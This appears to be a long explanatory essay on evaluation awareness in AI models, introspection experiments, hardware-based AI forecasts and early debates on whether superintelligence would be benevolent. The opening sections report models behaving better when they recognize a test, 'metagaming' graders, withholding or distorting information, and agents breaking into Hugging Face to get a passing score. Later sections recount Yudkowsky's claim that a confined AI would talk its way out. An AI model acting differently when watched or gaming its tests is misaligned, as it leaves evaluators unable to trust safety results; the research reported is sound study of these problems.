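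Anthropic now also examines its models' internal activity. For its latest system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), an investigator with tools for reading this activity in Claude Mythos 5.2 examined transcripts from an automated audit, and a second model scored them. In 43% of transcripts, evidence linked Mythos's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 36%, 35% and 32%. Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes this gap.

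#### Whether models detect only artificial wording

The models in these studies may be recognizing a style of writing rather than tests. Heidari and colleagues compared school math problems and questions from honesty tests with real chats, which anyone could tell apart. Li and colleagues found a subtler version of the problem when they had six models judge each other's transcripts, all from real use. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least test-like, and which model had written a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Rewriting up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect.

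Whether a model identifies a test also depends on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from two tests based on realistic work. It almost never answered that the transcript was a test when asked about the motive behind the request, but it gave that answer about nine times in ten when asked where the transcript came from. Both answers are reasonable, because the transcripts showed practical tasks that somebody had put into a test.

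So the scores probably overstate how well models understand their situation. For people who rely on a safety test, it hardly matters whether a model reacts to stilted phrasing or to something deeper if the reaction changes its behavior. The distinction matters more for fixing the problem, because developers can write better tests if the wording reveals that a model is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one attempt, in which models continue real conversations with the identifying details removed while another model simulates the results of their commands. Inconsistencies in the simulated results can still reveal that it is a test. OpenAI adds that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

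### How much a passed test proves

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and it has a test that a safe model passes 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 2.3%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognizes the test four times out of five and behaves well whenever it does. It passes 84% of the time, and the probability of danger after a pass is

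$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.84}{0.10 \times 0.84 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 8.9\%$$

The company has learned almost nothing from the test.

Models' ability to recognize tests has already made real results harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that special training had cut the rate at which its o3 model withheld or distorted information from 13% to 0.4%, but warned that the model's growing ability to recognize tests might have skewed the result. Heidari and colleagues note that in 2026 an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

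*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives the clearest sign of a model behaving better under test. Models were given a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark for agent behavior. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%, which could easily be chance. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, used only one task, and called the results very tentative. The experiment suggests a simple check that developers could run on their own tests.

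OpenAI found the opposite effect. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57% to 84% of test attempts, the models also mentioned being tested, compared with 5% to 24% in real use.

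The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings respected them 61% of the time. Models that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material did so 23% of the time. A model that takes a warning for an attacker's trick will ignore it, and would be right to do so if the guess were correct. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test with real cases only roughly. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models, but it was a poor guide to how often any of them would ignore a warning in real use.

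### Asking the model

The simplest way to find out whether a model recognized a test would be to ask it afterward, but its answer is good evidence only if models can report accurately on their own internal states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this ability in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in 2025). He found the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. Then he asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In other trials he injected nothing, to see whether the model would claim to notice one anyway.

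Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported the injection and named the concept before the injection had affected its writing in a way that could have revealed the answer. It did this only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. Lindsey warned that the model might have made up the rest of what it said about the experience.

Open models have similar limits. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, the best open model of its size at this task, on 500 concepts. The model detected the injection less than 32% of the time for 258 of them. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), found that Qwen and Llama models often detected that something had happened but named the wrong concept. Apples were a common wrong guess. Neither model raised a false alarm in its control trials, but with only 30 of those trials for Qwen and 50 for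 Llama, the actual false-alarm rates could still be several percent.

Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model almost always denied that anything had happened when a concept was injected, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection that faded toward the output. After the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. Suggestion alone can't explain this increase, because false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's guesses about which of nine concepts had been injected then carried 1.05 bits of information, compared with about 3.2 for perfect identification.

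A model's reports about itself aren't much use to an investigator if it misses most internal events, often misidentifies the rest and reports far more after reading an essay. These results also don't show that models are conscious, since a report can depend on an internal state without consciousness, as a car's oil-pressure warning does.

### How this differs from an awakening

Situational awareness can be measured, and like the awakening in older stories, it involves a machine that finds out what it is and changes its behavior. But while Skynet becomes hostile when it becomes self-aware, situational awareness gives a model no new goals, though it may help the model pursue the ones it has. The agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were in a test and used that knowledge to try to get a passing score. A model that cared about its users could use the same knowledge to flag a badly designed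 test. Situational awareness also comes in degrees and varies with the task, so a model does not acquire it at a single moment, as Skynet does at 2:14 a.m.

Vinge's idea that researchers would be surprised has held up better than his idea of an awakening. A model can come to think about how people will grade it without anyone intending it to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call such reasoning "metagaming", and OpenAI found that it had increased in o3 and later models during training meant to make them more capable. A new model can also differ from the last one in ways its testers don't expect. Shortly before Fable 5.2 came out, peralice published a post saying that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are being tested, and the post was out of date in four days.

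## Forecasts based on computer hardware

Several writers in the 1990s estimated how much computing a human brain does, worked out when a computer would do as much, and expected machines of human intelligence to follow before long. They used computer speed because it was much easier to chart than a machine's progress towards awakening. Nobody could predict when a machine would awaken, because nobody knew what would cause it.

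### Moravec's estimate

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each marking an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and refreshes them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each of these detections, so matching the retina would take

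$$100 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second} = 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much computing for its size, the whole brain comes to

$$1{,}000 \text{ MIPS} \times 100{,}000 = 100 \text{ million MIPS} = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second}$$

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. He multiplied the number of positions Deep Blue examined each second by the roughly 16,000 instructions an ordinary chess program needed for each, and got 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would have made the two evenly matched, as they nearly were. But nobody had measured that fraction. If the estimate for the brain had been ten times lower or higher, the fraction would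 have had to be a third or a three-hundredth, and either might have sounded plausible too.

Hans Moravec thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when a "brain" cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in power every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, but he allowed more time for machines to gain human abilities. He pictured these abilities as a landscape slowly being flooded. Arithmetic was already under water, and chess and theorem proving were going under. The peaks, such as locomotion and social interaction, might stay dry for another half century.

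Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain had grown over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he started in the 1970s with 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, by comparing switching in the brain and in computer circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>. He then scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10<sup>14</sup>. In the 1980s he had expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he wanted ten times the computing power for a tenth of the price, but still arrived at about 2030, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he had expected.

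If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power changes the forecast date for computers to match it by only about ten years.

### Vinge's window and Bostrom's range

Vinge based his 1993 forecast largely on the same hardware trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying since the 1960s that results would come within thirty years. Good, for example, had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

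Experts' estimates of the brain's computing power differed by far more than a factor of a thousand. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Even if computing power doubled every year, closing that gap would take 33 years.

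Bostrom used Moravec's figure as his lower estimate in 1998 and worked out a higher one from the brain's connections:

$$10^{11} \text{ neurons} \times 5{,}000 \text{ synapses} \times 100 \text{ signals per second} \times 5 \text{ bits} \approx 10^{17}$$

The product is actually 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, but the estimate is so rough that the difference hardly matters. He expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines of their own.

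These forecasts share the premise that hardware was the main obstacle, so intelligence would follow fairly soon after computers matched the brain. Moravec had a good argument for this premise. From 1960 to 1990, computers became vastly more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers' budgets shrank as fast as computers improved. He estimated that this is roughly the power of an insect's brain, which would explain why the programs had disappointed people. Bostrom repeated the argument and expected neuroscience to supply the missing software. His "wild guess" was that researchers would know enough about the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years.

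Vinge was more careful about software. He expected many false starts, so he thought that self-aware machines would need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. In a later conference talk, Vinge (2005) said the forecast could fail altogether if software improved only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold increase in computing would then add the same amount of usefulness.

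### When the hardware arrived

Moravec got the hardware date right. In January 2025, Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, at a list price of $1,999, which is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars. It can perform about 105 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, just over Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup>. Cards priced at around $1,000 to $1,200 had reached 10<sup>14</sup> as early as 2018 in less precise arithmetic that is good enough for neural networks.

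The match is loose because Moravec counted general-purpose instructions, whereas a graphics card does the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. He also estimated that the brain's synapses hold about 100 million megabytes, and believed that computers would continue to have roughly a megabyte of memory for each MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times less than his estimate for the brain.

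The forecast date for hardware as powerful as the brain held up much better than the premise that AI would soon follow. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Bostrom noted in a postscript to his paper that this exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he wrote that he had only meant to outline a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the chance of it at less than 50%.

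### Thirty years of a brain's work

One thing missing from these forecasts was the computing needed for learning. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 950 million seconds, so at Moravec's rate the brain has performed

$$10^{14} \times 9.5 \times 10^{8} \approx 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

Developers measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, three times the thirty-year figure, but was far less capable than a thirty-year-old. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A single RTX 5090 would need about 150,000 years to do that much arithmetic. Companies seldom publish these numbers, so newer models may have taken more.

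| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Grok 4's training compute compared with 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> | 500,000 times |
| Moravec, 1980s | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 50,000 times |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 5,000 times |
| Bostrom's higher estimate, 1998 | 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 times |

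With Bostrom's higher estimate, the gap almost disappears. The thirty-year figure also leaves out evolution, which gave the brain its starting structure, while a model's weights start out random. So it's hard to tell from the table how much less efficiently models learn than people do.

Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind that already exists, and for that purpose his estimate looks reasonable. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about 200 billion operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, this comes to 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, a tenth of his estimate. Finding good weights in the first place takes far more computation.

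Bostrom misjudged backpropagation, the algorithm that works out which way to change each weight in a neural network. He wrote that it was fine for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", and he hoped neuroscience would provide something better. Developers still use backpropagation, on networks with many billions of weights.

### Who would pay

In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate, but he was sure nobody would use one to build a mind. He asked why anyone would tie up "a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to make one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones.

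Moravec's answer, in the same paper, was that every animal has to learn for itself, whereas a factory can do the training once and copy the results into many robots. If a company spends $20 million on training and sells 20,000 copies, the training costs $1,000 per copy, the price at which he thought an artificial brain would make sense. With a million copies, it costs $20 per copy. Each copy still needs hardware to run on, but the hardware is comparatively cheap.

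He suggested that the factory's computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's. If the robot's computer ran at 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the factory's would run at 10<sup>17</sup>, and four months of training would take about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This is 500 times less than Grok 4's training compute, but much closer than the thirty-year figure. He had most of what he needed for a forecast based on training, but he didn't use it for his dates.

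Moravec's earliest plan came closest to what companies eventually did. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. He also thought researchers could develop the algorithms on the machine as it grew. By the end of the 1970s he had concluded no such project would happen.

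The money came about forty years later. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run to date, which rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that one data center Amazon built for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capital cost of $35 billion.

Spending on this scale made the price of a computer an unreliable basis for forecasts. If the computing that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in a decade. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. At fivefold a year, it grows almost ten-millionfold in a decade. Developers bought far more chips, switched to chips designed for neural networks and ran them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about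 a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs.

This pace will be hard to keep up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run grows fivefold each year while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of all AI computing doubles every year and is 32 times as large after five years. The computing power of the largest single data center tracked by Epoch AI has also grown less than fivefold a year, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Longer runs can't make up the difference indefinitely, because a company that trains a model for years will release it after its rivals have moved on to newer models.

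### Scaling laws and biological anchors

Moravec had argued that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave this a precise form for language models. They trained models of many sizes and found that the loss on predicting text fell smoothly as training compute $C$ increased:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. A loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67, and then to 2.38 after another tenfold increase. Researchers call relationships like this scaling laws, though they are measured trends that depend on how developers train the model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, beat one with 280 billion that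 was trained with about the same compute.

This is close to the failure Vinge described in 2005, in which each tenfold increase in hardware brings only a fixed gain. Progress continued anyway because developers kept multiplying compute. If ability grows with the logarithm of compute and compute grows fivefold every year, ability rises by the same amount every year.

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but nobody knew what loss would correspond to human-level research or the ability to run a company. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, returned to biology to try to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, one that changed the world about as much as the industrial revolution had. The smallest of her "biological anchors" was the computing a brain does in a human lifetime, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, assuming 10<sup>15</sup>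 a second for about a billion seconds. The largest was all the computing that animals' nervous systems had done during evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which combined the size of a brain-like network with the amount of data needed to train it. Her median date for a transformative model was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

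Cotra based her forecast on the compute needed for training, which Moravec had left out. But her largest anchor, the evolutionary one, was 10^17 times her smallest, the lifetime anchor. Even if training compute had kept growing fivefold every year, it would have taken 24 years to get from one to the other, so the forecast date depended heavily on how much weight she gave each anchor. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as the lifetime anchor. Given what models can now do, the evolutionary anchor looks far too high.

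### Task length and research speed

Forecasters then found methods that did not rely on comparing computers with the brain. In 2025, METR measured the length of a set of mostly software tasks by how long they took people, then estimated the task length at which each AI model succeeded half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, used this trend to predict when AI would take over all coding at a leading company. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any length would. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires about 7.4 doublings, or 4.3 years at the old pace. Reaching tasks that take a working year requires 11 doublings, or 6.4 years.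 Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. If each takes 10% less time than the last, AI would reach year-long tasks in four years instead of 6.4.

So in August 2026 the group added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, its favorite, the group subtracts one from the speed-up and estimates how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5, and successive doublings bring the speed-up to 2, 3 and then 5. This method requires knowing the present speed-up, which is difficult because programmers are poor judges of their own productivity.

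The group's forecast dates have changed a lot. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI automating coding and reaching superintelligence in 2027, although its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later said that the group's actual forecasts at the time were for later dates. At the end of 2025, the group's new model forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

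The largest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They defined this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Vinge's window runs until 2030, so he may still turn out to be right, though for reasons that had little to do with the price of hardware.

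Most of their simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks, gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one gave the middle of 2028. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

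These methods are less independent than they look, because most of them start from data about one company over a short period. The group's most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The model's forecast may have been too slow, as the group concluded, or the 1.7 may be too high. METR's range for Anthropic starts at a total acceleration of 1.3. At that value, AI's 80% share of the increase would be a speed-up of only 1.24, hardly more than the 1.2 the group used for May. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

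Others moved their dates by less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people now expected full superintelligence that year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said the debate most urgently needed far more and better evidence.

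Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to argue that AI is progressing more slowly than influential forecasts imply. He points out that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while work inside AI companies is messier. Those forecasts imply that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years, but in October OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks on their own. Naam also found that the length of real tasks those agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He used little or no data from Anthropic, because it hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The most alarming forecasts rely mainly on data from Anthropic and the most skeptical one on data from OpenAI and Google, so some of the disagreement may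 reflect a real difference between the companies.

### The pace of institutions

On the same day as the AI Futures Project's update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people and organizations will limit the speed of change more than AI's abilities will. Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI with electricity and the internet. All three expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they point out that even if AI finds new drugs faster, the drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They want to find out whether testing could become faster, and which rules and institutions would have to change.

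This doesn't contradict a forecast about AI researchers, because a company could automate its research in 2027 while hospitals went on testing drugs at the old pace. Slow institutions are reassuring about some dangers, such as sudden mass unemployment. They are much less reassuring about AI that can cause harm without being adopted, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face or a system that does damage from inside the company that built it.

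Kapoor and colleagues disagree with the AI Futures Project about research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR's estimate for Anthropic, by contrast, is about well-specified tasks. If the gap is real, a laboratory's test scores could keep rising at twice the old rate while its agents remained poor at deciding what to investigate. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models, and a paper that passed review would be evidence against their view.

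## The belief that superintelligence would be benevolent

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive as early as possible, whereas most people who now forecast an early arrival mean it as a warning. In November 1996, he announced that his page *Staring Into the Singularity* included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He expected a superintelligence to be more moral than people and to know better than they did what was worth doing.

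### The argument for hurrying

Eliezer Yudkowsky came to this belief by reasoning from his own case. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of a series of 2008 posts criticizing his early views, he recalls that he had worked out his own ethics by reasoning. When somebody told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were in denial. Nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee, he thought, so morality must depend on intelligence, and superintelligence must bring "supermorality". In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Understanding this takes intelligence, but a player who understands it can still choose to betray the other.

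By 1997 he wanted an argument that didn't rest on intuition. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another post in the series, reconstructs it. The argument starts from the premise that nobody knows whether life has a meaning. If it has one, people are still arguing about what it is, so they probably need a superintelligence to find it for them. If it has none, no outcome is better or worse than any other, and building a superintelligence does no harm.

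Let $p$ be the probability that life has a meaning, and let $B$ and $N$ be the values, if it does, of building a superintelligence and of not building one. Building is then better by

$$p(B-N) + (1-p)(0-0) = p(B-N)$$

The second term is always zero, so someone who sees a 1% chance that life has a meaning should make the same choice as someone who is certain of it. Yudkowsky also argued that people who said a superintelligence would wipe out humanity meant either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was right. In the second case, they had no grounds for objecting.

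Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument eleven years later without rereading his old work, and he warned that his memory might be wrong. But the main step appears in a text from the time, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998). There he gave a "moderate probability" to the case in which a superintelligence becomes certain that all goals have zero value and stops acting. He didn't worry about this case because it "cancels out" of any decision about where to put effort. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) added that humanity's role in the cosmos was "to become or create our successors".

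Yudkowsky's view of confinement followed from this belief, since a guard has no good reason to confine a machine that is a better judge of right and wrong. In December 1999, when he predicted that a captive machine would talk its way out, he also wrote that "the correct thing to do is to let the AI out of the box". He said he would do it immediately, because he was the AI's friend.

Others hoped for less. Vinge mentioned in 1993 that Good had proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge liked the idea but said that most of his friends didn't believe it, since it's hard to see what the stronger party gains. *Singularity Analysis* includes one possible answer, a pact among superintelligences to give a quintillionth of their capacity to the species that created them. Before building their own superintelligences,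 a few species might be able to check what earlier ones had done, so superintelligences could benefit from having a good record. Yudkowsky thought this was improbable.

In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He thought people should give them every advantage and then bow out, with luck after a comfortable retirement. His optimism did not depend on the machines being especially kind, because he counted their success as humanity's own.

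### Knowing what is good and wanting to do it

In a 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky, Bostrom suggested that if morality favors giving people now alive a chance to survive the singularity, this should affect when and how hard to push for it. Yudkowsky (1998) thought people could leave such questions to the superintelligences. If the reasoning was correct, he argued, it would bind them too. If morality didn't bind them, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out whether it did except by trying.

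Bostrom replied that recognizing what is good and acting on it are separate abilities, which Yudkowsky had treated as one. He was willing to accept that a sufficiently intelligent machine could recognize what is good. Whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on how much weight it gave to morality, and some very intelligent people give it none. For example, a tax lawyer who understands fairness better than any colleague can use that understanding to find the most unfair loophole.

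Yudkowsky responded by attacking Bostrom's alternative, which was to build in a high value for human survival. He asked for a definition of "human", and imagined one so rigid that the machine would keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. He thought any error in the starting values would either cancel out or grow, and that nobody could know which. He put the chance that built-in constraints would lead to "paradise" at about 1%. Bostrom thought the risk of such a disaster was slim and that safeguards could reduce it further, such as a clause letting democratic decisions by humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws.

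Each had found a real weakness in the other's plan. The problem of rules meaning something their writers didn't intend became a large part of alignment research, and Yudkowsky did much of the early work on it. But his plan to build an AI that seeks correct answers would make the machine good only if finding the correct answer to a moral question also motivated it to act on that answer.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky identified this as an assumption he had never noticed making. He had thought that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had also assumed that whatever compelled every mind would be what people mean by "right". If the first assumption fails, a machine could prove that it ought to spare people and still not do so, much as someone can be convinced that they should exercise and not do it. If only the second fails, the machine would follow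 a rule that people might find monstrous.

He knew the objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic. He answered that by similar reasoning nothing could exist, since a real thing can only come from another real thing, yet things exist. He concluded that morality, existence and consciousness were linked mysteries that probably needed new physics, and that people needed a superintelligence to solve them.

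The same assumption explains what is missing from his calculation. He considered a world in which some outcomes are better by a standard that every mind must accept, and a world in which nothing matters. He left out a world in which things matter enormously to people, although no argument can make every possible mind care about them. Suppose someone gives the first world a 50% chance and expects building a superintelligence there to be worth 10. They give the world in which nothing matters 40%. The omitted world gets 10%, and building there costs 100, because the machine is indifferent to people and destroys them. The expected value of building is

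$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -5$$

The meaningless world still drops out, but the advice to hurry no longer follows.

### Yudkowsky's retraction

Yudkowsky gave up his position slowly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated benevolence as something designers have to produce, and analyzed how an AI's psychology might differ from a person's. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another of the 2008 posts, he still regarded this as a precaution and wasn't yet sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

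A science fiction story he was trying to write changed his mind some time after 2002. It involved a device that made a chosen outcome happen through a physical effect, without any thinking. He already had two examples of processes that produce unlikely results, natural selection and human intelligence. The device gave him a third, and he came to see intelligence as a process that steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities. The target is a separate part of the system, and the steering works equally well for any target.

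He then concluded that his 1997 AI design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have filled its surroundings with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. This is presumably because such tools would help with any purpose the machine might later discover. He was embarrassed that it had taken him six years to see this.

A commenter named Roko objected that not every mind is an optimizer of this kind, and that his own wasn't. Yudkowsky agreed that people aren't tidy optimizers but kept the conclusion. The objection matters more now than it did in 2008, because it's not at all obvious that a language model has a separate part that contains its target.

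### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, Bostrom stated the general point as the orthogonality thesis, in the same paper that introduced instrumental convergence. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, could go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

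Bostrom allowed for some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system has no room for a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which goals are possible, not how likely they are. Bostrom thought that designers might build a superintelligence that valued human welfare, but that it was "probably technically easier" to build one whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi.

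David Hume argued that beliefs never move anybody to act without some desire. If he was right, learning moral facts wouldn't be enough to change what a machine does. Bostrom didn't want to depend on Hume, so he added that even if some beliefs do motivate action, a stronger desire could override them, or a machine could be very intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man might schedule painful dental work for Tuesdays. He may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

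#### The moral realist's reply

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anybody wants. *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, gives them a good reply to Bostrom by arguing that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The machine that overtakes people has general intelligence, which includes the ability to consider whether a goal is worth having, while the machine that counts sand has only skill at pursuing the goal it was given.

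Bostrom's own 1998 definition of superintelligence makes this belief harder to dismiss. An intellect that beats the best people "in practically every field" should also beat them at moral philosophy, so if there are moral facts, it should discover more of them than people have. And if fully understanding that an act is wrong gives anyone some motive not to do it, as many moral realists believe, the machine will have that motive too. On this view, a machine that never questioned the value of counting sand wouldn't be superintelligent.

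The belief depends largely on the assumption that a machine that understands morality would be motivated to follow it. Some psychopaths can explain moral rules accurately and break them without remorse, though a moral realist can answer that they don't fully understand those rules. A machine that reconsiders its goals also has to judge them by some standard, and the obvious one is the goals it already has. Bostrom argued that a system usually has a reason to protect its final goals from change. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi would predict that caring about people would lead it to compute fewer digits. This tendency has exceptions, since people sometimes choose to change what they value, for example by having a child.

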